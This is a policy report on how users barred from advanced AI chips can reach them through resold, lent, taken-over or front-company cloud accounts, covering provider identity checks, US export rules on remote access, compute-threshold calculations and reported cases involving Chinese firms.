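# Resale, Lending and Takeover of Verified Cloud Accounts by Users Barred from Advanced AI Chips

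## What does a signup check prove, and what can change afterwards?

Developers of large artificial intelligence (AI) models need many specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Many developers rent them because data centres are expensive to build, commonly through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A cloud provider owns and runs the machines, and customers pay for time on them by the hour or under a longer contract. Customers need only an internet connection and can be in another country.

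The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, above all to China, so an organisation that cannot buy them may try to rent them from a cloud provider instead. It is a restricted user if a law or the provider's own terms bar it from that computing power. Providers check new customers partly to keep restricted users out. But a customer who has passed the check can still sell computing time, hand over the login or lose the account to a thief. Someone else can then use the machines while the provider's records still show the customer it approved.

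Access of this kind is sometimes lawful, sometimes breaks only the provider's terms, and sometimes breaks the law. Which applies depends on who the outsider is and what the provider has agreed to, and much less on the technical route.

### What a provider asks before it rents out a machine

Under IaaS, the provider maintains the hardware, while the customer chooses the operating system, software and data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers know from billing records what hardware a customer uses and for how many hours, but typically cannot, by design, inspect the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country.

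To open a basic account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer provides an email address, contact details, a payment method and a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. AWS places a small hold on the card and requires the billing address to match the bank's records. Activation usually takes minutes. If there is a problem with a payment method, Google may ask for a picture of the card or a bank statement to show that the person is its authorised owner, according to Google's *Verify payment information to continue*. These checks look designed mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills.

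Companies may have to provide more documents. In a Google forum thread, *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, a respondent advises an Indian firm to expect a request for a registration document, such as a certificate of incorporation, and for the identity document of an authorised representative, who need not be the owner or a director. A forum answer is weak evidence of policy, but this one is consistent with Google Cloud's *Verify your identity*, a marketplace help page that explains how an organisation can nominate a new person for verification after an administrator has left. So although the organisation is the customer, the person whose identity Google checks can be whoever runs the account at the time.

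*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that industry commenters told the US Commerce Department in 2021 that there was "no uniform set of data" collected at signup, and that an email address and a payment method were the normal minimum. The document is a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. It would require providers to collect at least a foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means and source of payment, the places where they will use the service, and the internet (IP) addresses from which they reach the account. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent of it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws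 and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Egan and Heim would go further and ask for lists of directors and board members, each owner's nationality, the purpose of the computing and details of anyone the customer sublets it to. They meant these questions for customers with enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A firm with a few dozen GPUs would probably not come near that threshold.

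List screening compares the names a provider has collected with government lists of restricted parties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies the lists relevant to chip sellers: the Entity List (foreign organisations to which certain exports need a licence), the Treasury's sanctions lists, and BIS's lists of denied persons, unverified parties and military end users. Automated services can compare the names, but they can miss a buyer hidden behind a complicated corporate structure if ownership data is incomplete or outdated. Avellar and Grunewald consider these checks useful before a sale but say they cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. Their paper is about exports, but the same limitation applies to cloud accounts and arguably matters more there, because a rental continues for months after the check.

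Each item in a signup check proves something fairly narrow. A phone code proves that somebody could receive a message at that number at that moment. A certificate of incorporation proves that a company exists, and a clean screening result means that none of the names supplied matched a list that day. Heim and colleagues add that customers can potentially spoof much of the information, including IP addresses. Even if every item is genuine, the provider learns who holds the account, but its only information about who will run the work on the machines (the end user) is the customer's own statement of its plans.

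Providers deal with this gap by contract. AWS's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. The agreement therefore establishes who is answerable to AWS, but not who was using the account.

### One firm and four roles

Suppose a small software firm in Singapore rents eight servers with eight GPUs each to build a program that reads shipping documents. The 64 GPUs supply 46,080 GPU-hours if they run nonstop for 30 days. A director showed her passport and the company's registration papers at signup. The finance manager pays the bill with a company card. An operations engineer controls the top-level login and creates logins for colleagues, and a few machine-learning engineers use the GPUs.

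Even in ordinary use, a cloud account involves four roles: being verified, paying, controlling the login, and running the work. At signup, the provider treats whoever fills them as one customer. This is usually harmless because everyone involved works for the same company.

Now suppose the project shrinks, and the firm sells time on 48 of the GPUs to an outside company. This is resale, with or without the provider's permission. The firm remains the verified customer and keeps control of the account, but it gives the buyer access to six of the servers, and the buyer now runs its own work on them. The buyer's money covers most of the bill, although the provider still charges the firm's card as before.

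Account lending goes a step further than resale because the firm knowingly lets someone else use the account itself, free or for payment. Selling the login outright counts too. The operations engineer might give a friend's start-up the top-level login for a month, or the director might sell it for good. Some or all control of the login passes to the other party, and so does the work done on the account. A borrower may leave the firm's card in place and repay the firm privately, while a buyer may prefer to enter its own card, which leaves a trace in the billing records. Lending and resale can overlap, and a firm that sells time by passing out a spare login is arguably doing both. It is therefore useful to ask how much control of the account the holder has kept.

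In an account takeover, someone gains control without the holder's consent, for instance with a stolen password. Someone else then uses the login and runs the work, but the firm that holds the account still gets the bill, which may be how it finds out. The thief need not be the restricted user and can sell the access to someone else, so a single account can go through a takeover and then something very like resale.

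The director's passport and the registration papers stay valid throughout. The verified identity is the only role that does not change, and it is the one the signup check examined most closely.

| Route | Does the holder consent? | Has the provider permitted it? | Who has a reason to complain? | What the provider would have seen at signup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Yes | Sometimes, by separate agreement | The provider, if it gave no permission | A genuine firm, perhaps a declared reseller |
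| Account lending | Yes | Rarely, except for contractors doing the holder's work | The provider | A genuine firm |
| Account takeover | No | No | The holder, who gets the bill, and the provider | A genuine firm |

In resale and lending, both parties want the arrangement to continue, so the provider can't count on either to report it. Whether the provider permits the arrangement is also separate from whether it is legal. A provider can approve a reseller whose customer turns out to be legally barred, and a firm that lends its login to a neighbour who may legally rent GPUs has broken its contract but probably not the law.

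Most sharing and resale is ordinary business, and providers write their contracts to allow for it. The AWS customer agreement forbids customers to resell the service or to sell or transfer their logins, but it lets them give private keys to agents and subcontractors working on their behalf. The Singapore firm could therefore bring in a contractor to tune its model without breaching the agreement. The AWS partner terms say that membership of the company's partner network does not by itself authorise resale. Authorised distributors can sell the service, and their customers join their accounts to a management account that the distributor specifies. A distributor may also create the accounts for a customer who has agreed to this in writing. AWS advises such a customer to ask the distributor for the top-level login when the accounts are created, because AWS will not release it. A legitimate customer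 can therefore start with another company holding its top-level login.

The firm's own clients also upload shipping documents to a program that runs on the rented GPUs. They benefit from the computing power and may connect from anywhere, but the firm is still running the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treated resale as normal in its proposal, which would have counted US resellers as providers with their own duty to identify customers. An outsider on the account is therefore weak evidence by itself that a restricted user is behind it.

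### The front company

A front company differs from all three routes because it exists to serve the restricted user from the start. Suppose the Singapore firm had never meant to read shipping documents, and someone had registered it to rent 64 GPUs for an organisation that could not rent them itself. The registration and the director's passport would be real. The firm would pay on time with the restricted user's money, and the restricted user's engineers would run the work from the first day.

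When the customer is a front from the start, nothing has to change after signup. A later check against the original file may find a perfect match, because the file described the front. Avellar and Grunewald note that entities trying to evade export controls often hide ownership behind shell companies or other intermediaries, and banks have faced the same tactic. According to Egan and Heim, shell companies have made enforcement difficult for the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, despite a system of customer checks much older and costlier than any cloud provider's. Better research into owners and funding might expose a front, but it could do so at signup as well as a year later. With resale, lending and takeover, the original answers may have been true, and there is a later event to discover.

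### Checking again

Periodic review means checking a customer again at fixed intervals, say once a year, whether or not anything looks odd. The provider confirms that the company is still on the register, asks whether its owners or directors have changed, and checks the names against the current lists. It can also ask what the customer is now using the machines for and whether anyone else has access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal would require providers to verify periodically that a customer's information was still accurate, and to make customers report new beneficial owners between reviews. Each provider would set the interval based on its own assessment of risk. In an annual review of the Singapore firm, someone at the provider would reopen the director's file and send her questions.

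In behaviour-triggered review, the provider checks a customer again when the account's use changes or something unusual happens, rather than on a fixed schedule. Egan and Heim suggest doing this when a contract grows beyond the stated project, or when the pattern of use doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training a model where the customer had spoken only of running one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of possible warning signs includes anomalous account activity and reports from customers, police or victims of identity theft. Heim and colleagues describe spot checks prompted by a report or a suspicious event, and compare the follow-up to a bank asking a client to explain a strange transaction. The provider might question the Singapore firm if its 64 GPUs, busy only in office hours for half a year, suddenly ran through every night under a previously unused login.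 The firm might have sold the time to a stranger, but the change could also have an innocent explanation, such as engineers working to a deadline.

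## Who is barred from renting advanced chips, and who has to check?

Selling the Singapore firm's spare GPU time to a Chinese company breaches the AWS agreement unless AWS has approved the sale. Whether it also breaks US law depends mostly on the date and the amount of computing power. Until 19 November 2026, US export controls usually allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not buy. Since then, a new BIS rule has restricted such rentals, but only for large amounts of computing power, probably only in data centres outside the United States, and only if the party responsible for the chips knows where the computing power is going.

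### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the EAR, a company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States or to reexport it from one foreign country to another. It may also need one for an in-country transfer, which is a change in who uses the chip, or for what, within one foreign country. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia.

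In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As a result, before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed companies to host a program on a US server for foreign users as long as the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

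Treasury sanctions forbid Americans to provide services, including server rental, to a blocked person or company. BIS also restricts what Americans may do to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. In May 2025 it warned that supplying the computing power to train an AI model could count as support if the provider knew the model was intended for either purpose.

The Entity List is narrower than sanctions because it covers only shipments. Under the 2009 opinion, a listing did not by itself stop an organisation from renting. BIS extended the shipment restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations in September 2025, then suspended the extension six weeks later. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it decided otherwise.

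Since 17 November 2023, a BIS rule has also taken into account where a company is headquartered, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are destined for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list. A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a licence to have H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, shipped to its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could install the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company.

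### Attempts to make providers check

The customer-identification rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would also have required each US provider to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own written identification programmes, and to stop dealing with any that did not. Providers would have had to re-check customers periodically, certify their programmes to BIS every year, and report when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have submitted such reports through the US provider.

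BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The training-report requirement also lost much of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. The identification requirement rests on a January 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. BIS could therefore still finalize that part, but for now the proposal does not require anyone to identify or re-check foreign customers.

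The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and also controlled the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could in some cases have aided a violation if a customer trained a model on its machines and then exported it. In such cases the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and to apply for a licence if necessary. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it.

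In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. It made licensed sales possible again for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. To get a licence, the seller has to show that the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS also requires a list of remote end users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. These requirements concern who is running the work, which a signup check rarely establishes. But they apply only to chips sold under these licences, so they don't cover an account in Singapore.

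In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips as well as their movement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the signals from Washington mixed that month, because Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access just as BIS reopened chip sales. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expected the bill or something like it to move forward. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it as upcoming legislation, so it was not yet law.

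Exporters were unsure how many of the earlier rules still applied after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) said that the licence requirement for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. It also said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop their ongoing activity. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets the guidance the same way. An operator renting chips to Chinese customers could reasonably have been reassured by the statement about ongoing activity, but that reassurance lasted less than six months.

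### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual consultation, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

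The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

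The provision covers the main classes of AI chips, the servers built around them, and related software and technology. Putting the chips into a foreign-made product does not exempt them. The EAR stop applying to many other foreign-made goods when US content is a small enough share of the product's value, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies cannot rely on that allowance for these items.

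Logging in to a server is still not an export, but BIS has made remote use by certain companies a prohibited purpose, and nobody may ship or reassign chips for that purpose without a licence. In Wiley's view, BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without overturning it entirely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, loosely describes BIS as treating remote access as an export. The headquarters test applies to a data centre's customers, so a data centre in Norway with a large Chinese customer is within the rule. CyberScoop wrongly places the data centres themselves in embargoed countries.

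The headquarters test covers both a company and its ultimate parent, whatever address is on the account. A Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, even if it was founded in Germany and employs only Germans. A Singapore company with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent apparently does not, provided that its headquarters really are in Singapore. BIS nevertheless expects data centres and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places. This check goes further than identifying the ultimate parent, and would also reveal a minority Chinese shareholder whose stake does not necessarily trigger the licence requirement.

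For resale and account lending, the most important part is probably the treatment of later changes, because a provider cannot rely on what was true when it installed the machines. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for European customers and two years later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese company, the new use requires a licence even though the original export was lawful. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer has to obtain that licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a party that had no role in the original sale.

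Data centres already providing this much computing power to such companies had 90 days to get a licence to continue, a period that ends on 17 February 2027 by AIAIAI.FYI's count. BIS warns that those who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which reads more like a threat to cut off their chip supply than a finding that they have broken the law.

The legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely is not entirely settled, however. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it. The older rule may be part of the reason, because it covered chips "destined for" a Chinese company. BIS could argue that this included chips bought to serve a single Chinese tenant, even if someone else owned them. The 2009 and 2014 opinions weigh against that argument. They make ordinary rentals before the newer rule look lawful,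 but the legality of a data centre built for one Chinese customer is less clear.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running. IaaS providers typically cannot see this, so they would presumably have to depend on the customer's description or on indirect signs.

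The same rule also restricts shipments by destination. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. This applies to all customers except companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, which are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Qualifying shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

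### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's computing speed as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS introduced TPP in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, to restrict chips by their performance.

According to Nvidia's specifications, the standard server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but TPP is calculated without that shortcut. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion.

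- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. The 758th chip crosses the threshold.
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3. The 334th chip crosses it.

The H100 figure agrees with an older calculation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year under a special exception. A post in the *Artificial Intelligence thread* on a defence forum put the licence-free amount at 1,699 H100s, which works out to 15,833 TPP per H100.

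If the Singapore firm's 64 GPUs are H100s, they total 1,013,248 TPP, about 8 percent of the threshold. The 48 that it resells come to about 6 percent. On their own, they would not require a licence under section 744.24, even if everyone knew that the buyer had its headquarters in Beijing.

TPP measures speed, so a TPP threshold doesn't limit how long a customer keeps the chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the threshold, would use that many GPU-hours in about five months. The threshold seems likely to prevent the largest training runs but only slow smaller ones.

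BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between two such sites.

It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the computing power provided to different customers. In its opening explanation of the rule, BIS refers to power provided to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in the next. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre. Each firm rents 1,583,200 TPP, far below the threshold, but together they rent 15,832,000, well above it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest, and says the threshold and the method of adding up power are key issues for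 public comment. This may be the rule's most important open question for the resale of small amounts of computing power. If BIS adds customers together, the Singapore firm's 48 chips could push a data centre over the threshold.

### Data centres inside the United States

The licence requirement may not cover data centres in the United States. BIS describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located", but calls them "overseas data centers" in its summary, and in a press release BIS (2026) gave the purpose as preventing evasion through "data centers in third countries".

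The EAR's definitions make the narrower reading more convincing. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Moving a chip from a US warehouse to a US data centre is none of these, because the chip does not leave the country and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. "Wherever located" most likely means any foreign country, including close allies. A Chinese company can therefore probably still rent 800 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this provision, although sanctions and the weapons and military-intelligence restrictions would still apply. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals, because it would not depend on the chip crossing a border.

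These examples show how the provision would probably apply to a new rental when the buyer has a parent company in Shenzhen and the operator knows this. They do not cover the separate licence requirement for shipping chips to Singapore or Malaysia.

| Chips the buyer can use | Total TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 H100s in Singapore | 759,936 | No, unless BIS adds in other customers |
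| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites in Malaysia | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 300 B200s in Germany | 10,800,000 | No, unless BIS adds in other customers |
| 400 B200s in Germany, only for recommending products in an online shop | 14,400,000 | No, because of the exemption |
| 800 H100s in Virginia | 12,665,600 | Probably not |

### What "knowledge" means when a customer passes access on

When an account is resold or lent, the operator may not know that the new user exists. Section 744.24 applies only if the party exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes both being sure of a fact and being aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

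Suppose the operator of a Malaysian data centre rents 800 H100s to a trading company in Singapore, which passes them all on to a developer in Shenzhen. The operator's duty depends on what it knows, even though the developer gets the same chips in every case. If the trading company names the developer, the operator has actual knowledge and needs a licence before it assigns the chips. If the trading company names nobody, but is a month old, employs no engineers and asks the operator to send its invoices to Shenzhen, the operator may still have knowledge, because a Chinese user is highly probable and ignoring the signs is no defence. If the trading company has a real product, its own engineers and convincing forged client contracts, the operator probably has no knowledge and has not broken this provision.

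The same reasoning protects an operator when a thief takes over an honest customer's account, at least until something reveals the theft. If the operator discovers the Shenzhen developer in the third month and keeps providing access, BIS could treat a renewal or a new allocation of chips as a new transfer made with knowledge.

It is less clear how far an operator must investigate before it can claim ignorance. BIS has long told exporters that, without warning signs, they have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them, although they must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. The new rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers. That seems to demand more, but the checks it spells out concern who owns or controls the customer. They would expose the trading company if it were a Chinese subsidiary, but could easily miss an independent Singapore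 company with Chinese buyers.

Those buyers still matter because the rule covers indirect access. BIS's summary does not explicitly require collecting the names of a customer's own customers, although BIS does require a list of remote end users for licensed sales to China. A careful operator would probably still ask any customer that resells computing power for the names of its buyers, or at least for a written statement of where those buyers and their ultimate parents are headquartered, and a refusal would be a warning sign.

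The trading company cannot claim ignorance, but its liability is also unclear. BIS requires the data centre's owner or operator "or other party making the transfer" to get a licence, and it is uncertain whether a company makes a transfer when it resells time on chips it neither owns nor holds. BIS can also pursue anyone who causes or aids someone else's violation, but this may be difficult if the operator knew nothing and so committed no violation. Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, require wilful conduct, and deliberately hiding a buyer to avoid the licence requirement would be strong evidence of that.

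At the Singapore firm's scale, selling time on 48 GPUs to a Chinese company without AWS's permission is a breach of contract, and probably nothing more if the buyer is not under sanctions and the data centre's total stays below the threshold. For larger customers, the operator's liability depends heavily on what it has noticed. This gives cautious providers a reason to check, but also gives cynical ones a reason to keep few records.

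## What has been reported about Chinese organisations reaching US chips through others?

Few of the publicly reported cases resemble the imaginary Singapore firm that sells spare GPU time without AWS's knowledge. Most involve a signed contract and far more chips, and most apparently broke no US export rule at the time. Many of the Chinese organisations were not restricted users in the strict sense, because US law stopped them from buying the chips but let them rent them. The cases still show how many companies can stand between a chip's owner and its end user.

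### Tender documents, 2023–2024

Chinese public bodies often have to publish what they want to buy and who sold it to them, which makes their purchases unusually easy to study. In August 2024 Reuters published a review of more than 50 tender documents posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. VOA carried the story as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which reported that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technologies or cloud services. Eight of the 11 wanted computing power and the other three wanted AI models from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Reuters' companion list, published by ThePrint.

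Four of the 11 organisations named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. In the clearest case, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, according to a tender document from March 2024. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology for an unspecified project. Neither the university nor Yunda replied to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws, inside and outside China.

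In April 2024 the Southern University of Science and Technology, also in Shenzhen, paid 196,000 yuan for four months on one server with eight A100s, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. At that price, Shenzhen University's money could have bought less than 1 percent of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3.

Two of the other AWS tenders are weaker evidence than they first appear. In August 2023 Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, spent 85,000 yuan on an account meant to give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS said that nearly all of this small purchase was for skills training and that the rest used no restricted chips. Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba for its language model. The lab told Reuters that it never made the purchase, but Reuters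 could not confirm whether it had.

The fourth buyer, the National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, helps Chinese companies design chips. It spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Anthropic said that it did not allow customers or end users in China to access Claude, and AWS said that Anthropic's licence agreement applied to customers who reached Claude through AWS. If the centre's staff used the account from China, they broke those terms. This would be the clearest breach of terms in the review, although it concerns access to a model rather than to chips.

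Yunda may simply have been a local supplier that played no part in hiding the university from AWS. Amazon was openly courting Chinese customers at the time, and two former executives told Reuters that it had sales teams dedicated to those customers. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China cloud regions. It also removed several promotional posts without giving a reason.

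In its report on the tenders, Reuters did not say whose name was on the accounts. This was ordinary authorised resale if Yunda opened an account for the university with AWS's approval, but account lending, and probably a breach of the AWS agreement, if Yunda handed over a login to its own account. Either way, Reuters reported that providing the chips through the cloud did not violate US regulations.

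The remaining five tenders for computing power did not identify a US cloud provider:

| Buyer | Date | What it sought | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou Institute of Advanced Research, part of the University of Science and Technology of China | March 2024 | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management |
| Southern University of Science and Technology, computer science department | April 2024 | Four months on one server with eight A100s | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
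| Tsinghua University | November 2023 | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each, for almost 500,000 yuan | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| China Coal Research Institute | June 2024 | Four servers with A100s | None reported |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which runs an academic database | Not reported | A three-year cloud account with access to A100s | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology |

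The Suzhou request is by far the largest. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so 4,000 of them come to almost 20 million, well above the threshold that BIS set in November 2026. But Reuters could not find out who the cloud provider was, and the machines may already have been in China. Chinese companies could buy A100s lawfully until the United States restricted them in 2022, and smugglers have brought in others since. A foreign provider's customer checks would not affect a Chinese institute renting chips that are already in China.

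The Commerce Department put the institute's parent university on the Entity List in May 2024, after the tender. Even an earlier listing would probably not have stopped a rental.

### Leases in third countries

Much larger deals have been reported outside China. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. If the chips were B200s, a Blackwell model, they amounted to 82.8 million TPP, almost seven times the November 2026 threshold. Giving INF Tech remote access did not require a licence in 2025.

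Tan also reports the argument that deals of this size may matter less than the total suggests, because 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is plausible for the largest models of 2026, but not for every model worth worrying about. Even if Blackwell chips were no faster than the older H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, 2,300 of them could supply the same number of GPU-hours in about seven weeks.

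In Tan's largest example, Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s (540 million TPP) from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. Tan adds that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time.

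These are leases, and Tan does not call them clandestine or illicit. If Tencent dealt with the Japanese provider under its own name, as Tan's description suggests, a signup check would have identified it correctly, but the provider could still have accepted the business until the law gave it a reason to refuse.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that other renters had used brokers who hid their identities. Such a broker might own the machines, resell time on someone else's, or lend out an account, and the hidden identity alone is not enough to tell which. Provider checks matter most if the broker is a customer of a larger cloud company, because that company would have verified the broker but have no record of the end user.

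### Kimi K3 and the BIS review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on benchmarks. A senior White House official responded by alleging that Moonshot had acquired top Nvidia chips illegally and was also using such chips remotely, with help from an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips abroad, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

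BIS staff were drawing up one list of countries where black markets move restricted chips physically into China, and another of countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. The first was normal work for an export enforcement office, but remote use was still legal in August, and it was unclear whether BIS had the power to police cloud contracts. The Commerce Department had also shelved a draft rule curbing chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS restricted both the sales and the large rentals three months later.

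The accusation against Moonshot is weak evidence. The official did not identify the Thai party, and a good benchmark score does not show which chips trained a model or how the developer obtained them. The accusation also combines two claims with different legal consequences. In July 2026, obtaining the hardware illegally would have broken export law, but logging in to chips that someone else had lawfully installed in Thailand would not have.

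The Next Web adds that buyers of chips for these data centres rarely name their Chinese clients, and the clients distance themselves from the arrangement even though the rules permitted it. Alibaba is the best-documented example.

### Alibaba, Apex and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI, has been one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed. It deals with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns.

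The shell is presumably Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary founded in Singapore in July 2023. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's review of corporate records, reports that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June. Customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba and that the payment was a deposit. Such deposits are common among "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and wait for a guaranteed customer before buying them.

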